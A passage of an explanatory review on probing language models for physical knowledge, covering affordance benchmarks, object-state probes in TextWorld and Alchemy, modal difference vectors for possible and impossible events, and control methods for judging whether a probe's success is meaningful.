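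Merullo and colleagues also checked whether the probe for sliding responds to the right feature of the motion. They reran ten simulations, changing one setting at a time, such as the object's mass, starting position or rotation. Rotation had the largest effect. When they stopped a round object from turning, the probe classified it as sliding instead of rolling. The distance travelled also had some influence. When an object rolled only a short way, the probe's output shifted away from rolling, but usually not enough to change the classification. Because they changed the simulated events and did not directly edit the network's activations, the test shows what the probe's output depends on but not whether the network uses that information.

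The study shows that predicting motion can add some information about affordances. We can't tell from it whether text would have been enough, because Merullo and colleagues didn't test any language models on the same objects.

### Adding properties to a frozen model

In *Plausibility Vaccine*, Chmura, Dauvet and Sabry (2025) instead taught physical properties directly to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, to help it tell plausible events such as "man ate dinner" from implausible ones such as "bucket drank phone". They froze ALBERT's own weights and inserted small trainable layers called adapters. GPT-4o, a much larger model, sorted 1,000 items by ten properties, including size, weight and rigidity, and each adapter learned to predict one property.

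Without the adapters, a classifier on top of ALBERT judged 55% of events correctly on one test and 50% on another, where guessing would get 50%. The property adapters raised these figures to 63% and 52%. This fits the view that such models don't connect properties with actions well by themselves. But most of the adapters learned their property poorly, with accuracies of 36% for weight and 31% for rigidity, so the experiment is a weak test of how much good knowledge of properties would help.

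GPT-4o's labels differed from human labels in an older dataset on fewer than 8% of the overlapping items for each property. The model, which was trained largely on text, had evidently learned a good deal about size, weight and rigidity.

### Later models and the 2019 prediction

More recent studies test whether models can infer an object's uses from its properties, the reverse of inferring that an object uses electricity because people plug it in. These studies score the models' answers and don't examine activations, but they are relevant to the claim that more data would not help.

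*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Jones and colleagues on sentences about someone drying his feet. People find it more natural to use a shirt than a pair of glasses. GPT-3 also distinguished the two, though less clearly than people did, while BERT and its successor RoBERTa did not. Like BERT, GPT-3 is a transformer trained only on text, but it is far larger and was trained on far more text. This suggests that increasing scale brought about at least part of the improvement that Forbes and colleagues expected only from new designs.

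Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the usual tool is missing. In one, the task is to sweep the floor without a broom, and the options are a wig, a bucket, laundry detergent and an irrelevant object. The wig is correct because its hair can work like bristles. The bucket and detergent are meant to mislead a model that relies on association, since both often appear in texts about cleaning.

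When told to evaluate each option before choosing, GPT-4o got 86.0% right and people 88.2%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The older GPT-3.5 got 52.3%. It never chose the wig in the first experiment, and its output stated that a wig is not a cleaning tool. With nine options instead of four, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 71.0% and people's to 79.1%.

Both models did badly on the problem of cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The correct answer is a ruler, which 80% of people chose, but the models treated it as too blunt and usually chose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues think that knowing a ruler is sharp enough to cut a cucumber may require experience of handling such objects. One problem isn't enough to establish this. GPT-4o was also trained on images, so its success on other problems doesn't come from text alone.

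These problems still name the objects. *AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides them to prevent models from recalling what people usually do with, for example, a knife. The model sees eight possible affordances, such as "pierce through" and "conduct heat", and must work out which one the hidden object has. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface. A second model answers the questions using a list of the object's properties.

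Across 1,009 games, the best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right affordance 45.9% of the time. Five people who played part of the set averaged 64.2%. A simple program that asked the same 20 questions every time got 24.8%, and several of the smaller models did no better. The models did best when the affordance depends on a single property, as conducting heat depends on being metal (55.2% on average). They averaged 3.8% for sinking in water, which depends on the material, on hollow spaces and on whether the object soaks up water. The newest models weren't tested and may do better.

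The scores reflect both inference and the ability to ask good questions. After about the fifth question, the models' questions did little to narrow down the options. When Jiang and colleagues gave the models written rules about which properties make an action possible, success rose by an average of 17.7 percentage points in the games where a rule covered the right answer. This suggests that the models had been missing some of the links between properties and uses, although a player can also use a rule to decide what to ask about.

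In the other test, Jiang and colleagues changed the properties of objects in 30 games, for example by making a blade soft and flexible, so that a different affordance became correct. Two of the four models improved, Qwen3-14B from 20.0% to 50.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 43.3% to 50.0%. GPT-5 fell from 43.3% to 30.0%, a loss of only four games, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 36.7% to 30.0%, a loss of only two. The models rarely chose the action that would have suited the normal object. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did so most often, chose it in only five games, so most wrong guesses didn't come from recalling the object's usual use. Giving a model the full list of properties and asking only for the affordance would test whether it can infer one from the other without the guessing game.

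## Linear probes for object states and possible events

A transformer's activations can change when someone in a story locks a chest, while a word vector stays the same. Researchers have looked in these activations for the current state of particular objects, such as whether a chest is open, and for the difference between possible and impossible events, such as chilling a drink with ice and chilling it with fire.

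### Following objects through a game

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studies BART and T5, two small transformers with 139 million and 220 million parameters (adjustable weights). Each has an encoder, which turns the input text into activations, and a decoder, which writes the output. In the encoder, a token's activation can depend on the text after it as well as the text before it, so the activation for "chest" in the first line of a story can reflect what happens to the chest in the last line. This is impossible in a model that processes text only from left to right.

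The stories were transcripts of TextWorld games. Each transcript starts with a description of a room and continues with the player's commands and the game's replies. Li and colleagues fine-tuned BART and T5 on 4,000 transcripts from 79 game worlds, using only the text. They then froze the models, trained the probe, and tested it on 500 transcripts from nine other worlds.

The labels are facts such as open(chest), locked(door) and in(key, chest). Some are close to affordances. For example, matches(old key, door) determines whether the player can unlock the door with the old key. Linguists call the set of all situations compatible with a text its *information state*. A fact is true if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. After the sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key", in(apple, chest) is false, even though the sentence doesn't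 mention an apple, and eaten(apple) is unknown.

The game engine records which facts are true, but not which ones a reader of the transcript could know. Li and colleagues therefore trained another BART model to predict the facts from the transcripts, and labelled a fact as unknown when its prediction was uncertain. The labels partly reflect what a language model can infer from the text, which may make them somewhat easier for a probe on a similar model to predict.

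### One fact through the probe

Suppose the transcript describes a closed chest and the player then opens it. To check the fact open(chest), the probe goes through three steps:

1. The *proposition embedder* turns the fact into the sentence "the chest is open", runs it through the same frozen encoder and averages the activations of its tokens. This gives a vector e for the fact.
2. The *localizer* finds every mention of the chest in the transcript and averages the activations there. This gives a vector h for the chest. For a fact about two objects, such as in(key, chest), it averages over the mentions of both.
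3. The *classifier* computes a score for each of the three labels and picks the label with the highest score.

The score for a label t is:

score_t = eᵀ W_t h + b_t

W_t is a square matrix of weights, and b_t is a constant. The formula multiplies every entry of e by every entry of h, weights each product by the corresponding entry of W_t, and sums the results.

An invented example with two numbers per vector shows how the parts work together. Let "the chest is open" be (2, 1) and "the chest is locked" be (1, 2). The table for "true" leaves h as it is, the table for "false" swaps its two numbers, and "unknown" always scores 4. If the activation for the chest is (3, 1) after the player has opened it and (1, 3) while it is locked, the scores are:

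| Fact | State of the chest | True | False | Unknown | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open(chest) | opened | 7 | 5 | 4 | true |
| locked(chest) | opened | 5 | 7 | 4 | false |
| open(chest) | locked | 5 | 7 | 4 | false |
| locked(chest) | locked | 7 | 5 | 4 | true |

The probe uses the same weights to check any fact about any object. It could not do this if it only added a score for the fact to a score for the object. Forbes and colleagues gave their classifier a hidden layer to solve this problem. Multiplying the two vectors also solves it, and keeps the probe linear in the activation h. BART's vectors have 768 entries, so the probe's three tables contain about 1.8 million weights. With so many weights, the results mean little without baselines.

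### Results in TextWorld

The state score is the percentage of cases in which the probe gets every fact about the situation right. The entity score is the percentage of objects, or pairs of objects, for which it gets every fact right.

| Source of the answers | State score | Entity score |
|---|---|---|
| T5 with extra training on games | 53.8 | 96.9 |
| T5 without extra training | 38.9 | 94.3 |
| Network trained only on games | 14.4 | 81.2 |
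| Network with random weights | 11.3 | 74.5 |
| Assume nothing has changed | 9.7 | 74.1 |
| Most common state, no model | 1.8 | 81.8 |

The random network is the most informative baseline because its activations still differ from word to word. A probe that worked out the states from the words by itself should therefore have done well on them too. Most of T5's advantage comes from its original training on general text, since T5 with no training on game transcripts far outscored the network trained only on those transcripts.

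The entity score makes the probe look better than it is. Always guessing an object's most common state gets 81.8% of the entities right without reading the transcript, and many of the pairs are probably easy because most objects in a game have nothing to do with each other. The probe's 96.9% is still a large improvement, since it cuts the errors from about 18% to 3%. If a situation involves 20 objects and pairs in total, and the errors are independent, a probe with an entity score of 96.9% would get all of them right 0.969²⁰ = 53% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a score of 81.8%. Both figures are close to the actual state scores.

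The state score has the opposite weakness, because one wrong fact about the map makes the whole state count as wrong. The T5 probe got all the properties of objects right in 98.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for the random network, but all the relations right in only 54.4%, compared with 21.9%. For BART, Li and colleagues also counted errors by type of fact. The probe was wrong on 11.8% of the facts about which room lies north, south, east or west of another, but on only 0.47% of the facts about what is locked and 0.04% of those about what is open. These last two rates are so low partly because many of the facts are probably trivial, such as whether an apple is open. Still, the facts a player needs for handling objects are much easier to read out than the overall score of 53.8% suggests.

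Some of this success could come from matching words, since "You close the chest" nearly contains the fact closed(chest). But that command also makes open(chest) false, and only about half of the commands share any words with the facts they change.

### Reading one object's state from another

If a probe can read open(chest) from the tokens for "chest", the model may store the chest's state there. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the probe tokens for a different object, for example by trying to read open(chest) from mentions of the old key. They used only cases in which the transcript mentions both objects, and they compared the test to a control task.

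The probes did almost as well when given the wrong tokens. T5's state score fell from 53.8% to 50.4%, and BART's stayed at 50.2%. The entity scores fell by 1.4 percentage points for T5 and 2.4 for BART. Similarly, the T5 probe could read relations such as in(old key, chest) about as well from mentions of only one of the two objects as from mentions of both.

Li and colleagues conclude that an object's state is "roughly" local to its mentions, to a degree that depends on the model and the data. For TextWorld, even this qualified claim seems too strong. Every token in the encoder can draw on the whole text, so the activation for "key" can contain information about the chest. The probe can find that information because it also receives the sentence "the chest is open". Alternatively, the activation may contain no separate information about the chest. If the key was in a closed chest and the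 player is now holding it, the chest must be open, so a probe could infer the chest's state from the key's. Either explanation makes it harder to claim that the model has a separate record for each object.

The state score depended somewhat on which mention of an object was probed. With T5, it was 58.6% for the last mention and 51.5% for the first. Even the first mention, which usually comes before the player has done anything, contained a good deal of information about the final state.

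### Beakers of coloured liquid

Li and colleagues also used the Alchemy dataset, in which people wrote instructions for draining, pouring and mixing liquids in seven beakers. Each text starts by listing what every beaker contains (e.g. "the first beaker has 2 green"). The probe takes the activations for this opening description as input and must predict what each beaker contains at the end.

In the beaker task, each beaker's state was encoded mainly in its own description. Reading a beaker's contents from the description of another beaker worked barely better than guessing the most common contents, which was right for 32.4% of beakers. The colour words were the best tokens to read from. This locality differs from the TextWorld result, possibly because knowing one beaker's contents is little help in predicting another's.

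With T5, the probe was right about 75.5% of the beakers, compared with 62.7% for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed. It got all seven beakers right in 14.3% of cases, while the baselines that used no model never did. With BART, the error rate rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four. It was 13.3% for untouched beakers and 44.6% for those whose contents had changed. These last two figures are the most useful because they separate following a change from copying the opening description. The probe could do both, but it was much worse at following changes.

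Some of what the linear probe missed was probably in the activations in a less accessible form. When Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the encoder's activations, it got the whole state right in 53.5% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. A decoder can compute part of the state itself, so this doesn't prove that the encoder had already computed the states. However, a decoder attached to a random encoder got none right. In a separate experiment, replacing a beaker's activations with those of an empty beaker changed the instructions that the models wrote.

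### A readout in words

A linear probe needs labelled examples and can only detect the facts it was trained on. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, avoided these limits by having a language model describe its own activations. They took an activation from one run of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and inserted it into a second run, where the prompt asked the model to summarise a message. The activation replaced a meaningless word in that prompt, and the model summarised it as if it were the message.

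To compare this with a probe, they generated 12,900 TextWorld examples, each with a context, an object, a state the object was in and a state it was not in. They took the activation at the object's last mention, inserted it at the third layer of the new run and asked the model to choose between the two states. The model chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, with higher accuracy for activations from later layers. A linear probe trained on 100 examples was about as accurate.

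Chen and colleagues describe this as recovering 60% to 80% of the information about the object's state. That overstates the result, because choosing between two options at random would be right about half the time. An advantage of the method is that it was not trained on the labels, so it cannot have learned them from training examples. But nearly the whole language model acts as the classifier. It could predict a fridge's state just from the activation being about a fridge, or infer from other details that the fridge must be open. Inserting an activation for the same object from a text that doesn't mention its state would show how much of the score comes from such predictions.

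The choice of token also matters more here than it did with BART and T5, because LLaMA processes text from left to right. If the player takes the last item out of the chest and the text doesn't mention the chest again, the activation at the chest's last mention cannot reflect that it is now empty.

Smaller models did worse, mainly because they more often failed to choose one of the two options given. The 7-billion-parameter version failed to do so in 27.2% of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter version in 3.8%. When Chen and colleagues left out these answers, the smaller models were about as accurate as the large one. The smaller models evidently contained the information too, despite their lower scores.

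### Keeping track or looking back

These probes show what a model's activations contain after it has processed the text, but not whether the model updates a record of the world as it goes along. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such updating in larger, left-to-right models, mainly CodeLlama-13B. The texts describe the contents of seven boxes, followed by operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". Each text ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 1 contains the".

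Two kinds of linear probe were trained on the model's activations at the final "the". The first predicted which box, if any, each object was in. The second predicted only whether each object was in the box that the last sentence asks about. Counting only objects that the text mentions, the first kind stayed below 30% accuracy, where chance is about 12%. The second kind reached nearly 90%, where chance is 50%.

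Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information from the earlier text once it is clear which box matters, rather than keeping a running record of every box. The probes also did not find updated contents at the tokens of the operations. Earlier states of the box were not easier to read in earlier layers, so there was no sign that the models work through the operations in order across layers.

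The models handled removal particularly crudely, marking the removed object as something not to name without tying this mark to the box it came from. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new kinds of mistakes, which the models then made. A model can therefore often name a box's contents correctly without having a correct list of what is in each box.

Differences between this study and the TextWorld study may explain why the activations of BART and T5 contained the chest's state even though the models received no question about it. BART and T5 had extra training on the games, their encoders use later text, and the probes read activations at the mentions of the objects. Tang and colleagues looked for the whole situation in single tokens of models that had no such training. A fact may be easy to read at one place in the text and missing at another. For example, a probe for whether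 a chest will open might fail at "the chest is locked" and succeed a few sentences later, at "she tried to open the".

All these tests use very small worlds. The TextWorld games share one map, and the test worlds only rearrange the objects. Other work uses richer settings. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can track entities in naturalistic stories better than people can. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) applies linear probes to language-model agents in ALFWorld, the household environment in which models kept trying to pick up a second object, but its labels mark whether the agent's attempt at a task succeeds, not whether its hands are full or a cabinet is shut.

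### Possible and impossible events

Locked chests are a problem of circumstance, since anyone with the key can still open them. Chilling a drink with fire is impossible in any circumstances. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, studied sentences that differ in this respect:

| Category | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Someone chilled a drink using ice. | possible and common |
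| Improbable | Someone chilled a drink using snow. | possible but uncommon |
| Impossible | Someone chilled a drink using fire. | breaks a law of nature |
| Inconceivable | Someone chilled a drink using yesterday. | makes no sense in any world |

People can tell all four categories apart. But when Hu and colleagues asked how likely the events were, people rated the impossible and inconceivable ones about the same, close to zero. The categories therefore differ in more than likelihood.

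A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so the simplest test of its knowledge of events is whether it gives the sentence about ice a higher probability than the one about fire. But the probability also depends on how rare the words are. In *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) found that such probabilities reflect both plausibility and surface features of the sentence. The scores stayed largely consistent when a sentence changed from active to passive, but less so when synonyms replaced its words.

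### Modal difference vectors

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the categories in the activations instead. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the final word or phrase, such as "Someone built a bridge out of steel" and "Someone built a bridge out of soup". For each pair i, they subtracted the activation r_i⁻ for one category from the activation r_i⁺ for the other, and averaged over the m pairs:

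v = (1/m) Σ (r_i⁺ − r_i⁻)

The result is a *modal difference vector*, v, computed separately for each pair of categories, such as probable and impossible. A new pair of sentences is classified by taking the dot product of v with each sentence's activation. The classification is correct if the more plausible sentence has the higher dot product.

In an invented example, the steel bridge has activation (4, 0) and the soup bridge has (1, 1), while baking a cake in an oven has (3, 2) and baking it in a freezer has (2, 3). The differences are (3, −1) and (1, −1), and their average is v = (2, −1). If chilling a drink with ice has activation (2, 1) and chilling it with fire has (1, 2), their dot products with v are 3 and 0, so the method correctly picks ice.

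This calculation is the same as for the affordance vector, but applied to whole sentences in context. Again, the average difference equals the difference between the averages. Both averages contain the same bridges, cakes and drinks, so these topics largely cancel out. The method requires choosing a token and a layer but has no weights to fit, which leaves little room for memorising the examples.

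Lepori and colleagues used the full stop at the end of each sentence as the token. In a left-to-right model, only this token is the same in both sentences and can reflect everything in them. They chose the layer separately for each pair of categories by five-fold cross-validation. They computed v from four-fifths of the sentence pairs, tested it on the rest and repeated this until every sentence pair had been used for testing. They then recomputed v from all the sentence pairs at the best layer.

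They did this for eleven models. Four were versions of GPT-2, and the other seven came from the Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families and had 1 to 13 billion parameters.

### Tests on other sentences

A vector built from these sentences might only capture something peculiar to them, so Lepori and colleagues tested it on three older datasets. One includes events that are impossible for biological reasons, such as someone being born with two wings. Another reverses the roles in ordinary sentences, so that "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so a method that only checks which words go together would fail to tell them apart.

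The third dataset pairs "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" with the same sentence ending in "the traveler." A microscope fits the topic but cannot fund anything, while a traveler could, though this would be unusual. Sentence probability did well on the reversed sentences but was systematically wrong on pairs like this one. Only the modal difference vectors were reliable on both.

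In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability, sometimes by a wide margin, on all five comparisons that the three datasets allow. They also beat randomly chosen directions and the directions in which the activations for ordinary text vary most. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a news report on the study, gives an accuracy of roughly 85% for distinguishing improbable from impossible events, the most similar categories, where guessing would be right half the time. None of the three datasets contains both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so that distinction was tested only on sentences of the original type.

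The version Lepori and colleagues published in 2026 adds a check on word frequency. *Shades of Zero* estimates that the original sentences in the four categories are about equally common in large text collections, so the vectors are unlikely to simply separate common sentences from rare ones.

### Size and order of emergence

In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the vectors worked less well, and sentence probability sometimes worked better. In these models, a vector built from one kind of nonsensical sentence, such as one about chilling a drink with yesterday, did not reliably detect another kind, such as one about a laptop buying a teacher.

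The threshold is approximate because it comes from only six smaller and five larger models. Four of the smaller ones were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and was trained on much less text than recent models. Age can't fully explain the difference, though, because the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 also fell below the threshold. All of these models are small by current standards.

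Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions appeared in the same order whether they compared smaller with larger models, earlier with later layers, or earlier with later training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Inconceivable events separated from the rest first, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also struggle to tell improbable events from impossible ones.

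The distinction that the models learn last matters most for affordances in Gibson's sense, which include possible but unusual actions, such as standing on a chest to reach a shelf.

### Agreement with people

People don't always agree on which category a sentence belongs to. For example, some think it is impossible to clean a floor with a hat, and others think it is unlikely. Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors reflect this disagreement. They described each sentence by its position along three modal difference vectors, and trained a logistic regression on these positions to predict what share of people had chosen each category. The shares for each sentence were predicted after training on all the other sentences.

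The table shows some of their examples with Gemma-2-9B. It gives the percentage of people who considered each event possible, followed by the percentages predicted from the vectors and from sentence probability.

| Event | People | Predicted from modal vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
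| going without sleep for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| going without sleep for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| going without sleep for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from sentence probability hardly change from one event to the next, while those from the vectors follow people's answers fairly closely. The vectors had the advantage of providing three numbers per sentence instead of one, but three random directions, which also provide three, did worse. The vectors also did better than the alternatives across all the sentences, including at predicting how much people disagree.

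What the vectors measure is less clear. Lepori and colleagues compared positions along them with people's ratings of other features. The vector separating probable from improbable events correlated with how likely people think an event is, and the vector separating impossible from inconceivable events correlated with how easily people can picture the scene. The vector separating improbable from impossible events correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, ease of picturing, making sense and grammaticality, so it may partly measure how odd a sentence is. The same worry applied to the odd sentences that Forbes and colleagues gave to BERT.

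Brown University quotes Lepori as saying that the models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The study shows the weaker result that models sort events much as people do. To test for the constraints themselves, Lepori and colleagues suggest writing sentences that break different laws of physics in a controlled way and checking whether the vectors classify them all as impossible. They also report early evidence that adding the vectors to a model's activations makes its sentences less plausible.

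*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) examines logical rather than physical impossibility. Lee gave Gemma 3 4B a set of 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a square and a circle. A linear probe, tested on cases absent from its training data, separated coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 79% (the average of its accuracy on the two groups). Probes given only a statement's words or length scored at most 54%. The model's own answers separated the two groups less well, calling 58 of the statements paradoxes, including eight of the 17 coherent ones. The study is very small, and all the coherent statements were written as controls, so the probe may have detected something else about how they were written.

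### From events to affordances

Some of the event sentences come close to asking about affordances. "Clean a car", "clean a road" and "clean a cloud" keep the action fixed and vary the object, and the vectors rank the objects correctly. One could apply the same method to "Someone opened the chest" and "Someone opened the sunset".

But the vectors give a value for a whole event, and an event can be impossible for many reasons. A low value for a sentence about chilling a drink with fire reflects the combination of drink, fire and chilling, and doesn't show what fire is good for, such as heating the drink. The person in these sentences is also usually just "someone", but the value for "Someone lifted the chest" should differ between a toddler and a weightlifter. And because the sentences have no surrounding context, they don't indicate whether a chest is locked or open.

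The TextWorld probes take the current situation into account, but they decode facts that the game's designers had defined in advance. The labels did not include whether the player can open the chest now, although this follows from two that they did include, since the chest must be closed and not locked.

Combining the two designs would address the question more directly. A researcher could put "The chest is locked and nobody has the key" before "Someone opened the chest" and check whether the second sentence moves towards the impossible end of the scale. A control version could say that the cupboard is locked instead of the chest, to test whether the word "locked" alone causes the shift. Replacing "someone" with a toddler or a weightlifter would similarly test the effect of the actor's body.

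## Other explanations for a successful probe

Suppose a probe learns to distinguish things people can pour, such as milk, from things they can't, such as bricks. It may have memorised a label for every noun in its training set. It may also have learned another property that the pourable things share, such as being drinks or appearing in recipes. Probes that classify verb-noun pairs can also succeed by learning which verbs are common, without using the nouns.

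### Memorised labels

The activations for "milk" differ from those for "brick", so a probe with enough weights can memorise a label for each word. To measure how easily probes do this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained them on random labels, with each word keeping the same label wherever it occurred. The labels of different words are unrelated, so the probe can only memorise them. They call this a *control task*, and define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

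Suppose a probe for "can be poured" trains on sentences about 400 nouns and scores 92% on new sentences about the same nouns. We then relabel each noun by coin toss, so that "brick" may be labelled "pourable" and "milk" may not, and retrain the probe. If the retrained probe scores 85%, the selectivity is the difference, 7 percentage points. The original probe could then have memorised most of the real labels, though it may not have, so the 92% is weak evidence about the activations. If the retrained probe scored 55%, the selectivity would be 37 points, and memorisation could explain little of the result.

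Hewitt and Liang's own probes labelled each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, using ELMo's activations:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points to the real score and 21.6 to the random one. Shrinking the layer helped, but dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

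A control task of this kind only works if the test words also occur in the training set. If all the test nouns are new, no probe can predict their random labels better than chance, so the control score falls to about 50%. The pouring probe would then have a selectivity of 42 points however many weights it had. Testing on new nouns already rules out memorisation of individual nouns, so the high selectivity would not be further evidence against it.

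Assigning each word a random label also doesn't suit probes for an object's current state, because "chest" needs a different label when the chest is locked. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will help a model answer directly. Early activations help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising only an activation's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

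The equivalent for chests would be to shuffle "locked" and "open" among the sentences about chests, and to do the same separately for cupboards and doors. A probe could still learn that the chests in the data are usually locked, but not which chests are locked.

Low selectivity can have causes other than the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should be able to learn those labels from any representation, even one that makes words hard to identify.

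### Random networks and description length

Probes of random networks, which served as baselines for TextWorld and simulated motion, can score surprisingly well. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the weights in the layers above them with random ones. Probes still labelled parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. Another of their tasks, which includes recognising that herbs are the instrument in "The shaman cured him with herbs", is closer to affordances. Probes reached 69.1% on that task with the random network and 75.2% with the trained one.

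Kutluozen and Internò (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can succeed on any rich enough set of features, even a random one. In six vision models, they found that training added structure beyond that of a random network, but much less than a high probe score might suggest.

Voita and Titov propose measuring how hard the probe has to work as well as how accurate it is. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, and they retrain it on everything sent so far before each further block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions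 are cheap. With K possible labels and n₁ labels in the first block, the *description length* is:

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The sum runs over all the later labels yᵢ, and xᵢ is the activation that goes with each one. Here is an invented case with 1,000 labels for "can be poured", in which the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability:

| Labels sent | p, real labels | Bits | p, random labels | Bits |
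|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–400 | 0.8 | 97 | 0.5 | 300 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.9 | 91 | 0.7 | 309 |
| Total | | 288 | | 709 |

With more data, the probe might eventually memorise the random labels and reach the same accuracy on both tasks. The description length would still show that the probe needed far more examples to learn the random labels.

Voita and Titov found a case where accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, their probe scored 93.7% on the real parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels, but the real labels took 173 kilobits to send and the random ones took 302. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, but their description length, the number of bits needed to send them, was never shorter. Description length also separated the trained network from the random one more clearly than accuracy did,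 with parts of speech taking 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one.

A short description means the labels follow a simple rule in the activations, but it doesn't identify the rule. If all the pourable things in the data are drinks, a probe that detects drinks will produce a very short description.

### Verbs that suit almost anything

Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, studied classifiers for pairs such as cat–animal, where the second word names a category that includes the first. The classifiers had largely learned which words are typical categories, so they tended to accept "animal" whatever came before it. Levy and colleagues called this *lexical memorisation*. A probe trained on affordance pairs can likewise learn to accept a verb like "carry" whatever the object, and in Forbes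 and colleagues' data a baseline given only the verb scored 0.82.

How researchers split the data determines whether they notice. Take 100 nouns and 50 verbs, which make 5,000 pairs. If we choose the test pairs at random, nearly every noun and verb also occurs in training, and the classifier can memorise how popular each one is. Suppose we instead set aside 20 nouns and 10 verbs, and train only on the 3,200 pairs made from the remaining words. The other 1,800 pairs provide three tests:

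| Test pairs | Number | What the classifier may have memorised |
|---|---|---|
| New nouns, familiar verbs | 800 | which verbs suit most nouns |
| Familiar nouns, new verbs | 800 | which nouns accept most verbs |
| New nouns, new verbs | 200 | nothing about either word |

A score of 85% on the first test and 60% on the last would suggest that the classifier relied on popular verbs. The drop could also mean that 40 verbs are too few to learn from.

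Even the last test leaves a loophole. Common verbs probably suit more nouns than rare ones do, and a word's vector can reflect how common the word is. A classifier could therefore guess that an unfamiliar verb is popular. To close this loophole, we can arrange the new words in squares:

| | bread | soup |
|---|---|---|
| slice | yes | no |
| pour | no | yes |

In a square of two verbs and two nouns, each word appears in one correct pair and one wrong pair, so a word's popularity doesn't help identify the correct pairs. Consider a classifier that adds a score for the verb to a score for the noun and answers "yes" when the sum exceeds a threshold. The two correct pairs contain the same four words as the two wrong pairs, so their sums have the same total. The correct pairs therefore can't both be above the threshold while the wrong pairs are both at or below it, and the classifier gets at most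 three of the four answers right. If a square counts only when all four answers are right, this classifier scores zero, while random guessing scores 1 in 16 on average.

A linear probe on two separate word vectors adds scores in this way, so it would fail every square. A linear probe on the activation for a whole sentence, such as "She poured the soup", could pass, because the model has already combined the words. Both nouns in this square are foods, so the probe cannot rely on a broad topic. It could still rely on how often "pour" and "soup" occur together, so the results should include a baseline that uses only such counts.

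### Category, frequency and format

Most things that people pour are liquids, so a probe for "can be poured" may instead detect liquids. This would be partly right, since being liquid is usually why people can pour something. But the probe would be wrong about sand and rice, which people pour, and about a lake, which they don't. Testing it on exceptions like these would show which property it detects. A probe may also detect word frequency if the pourable examples have common names like "milk" and the others have rare ones like "estuary".

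The source of the sentences can matter even more. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 750 problems. A third were meant to require deduction, a third induction, and a third abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a different benchmark, with its own wording and subject matter. The abduction problems also had two answer choices, while the others had four.

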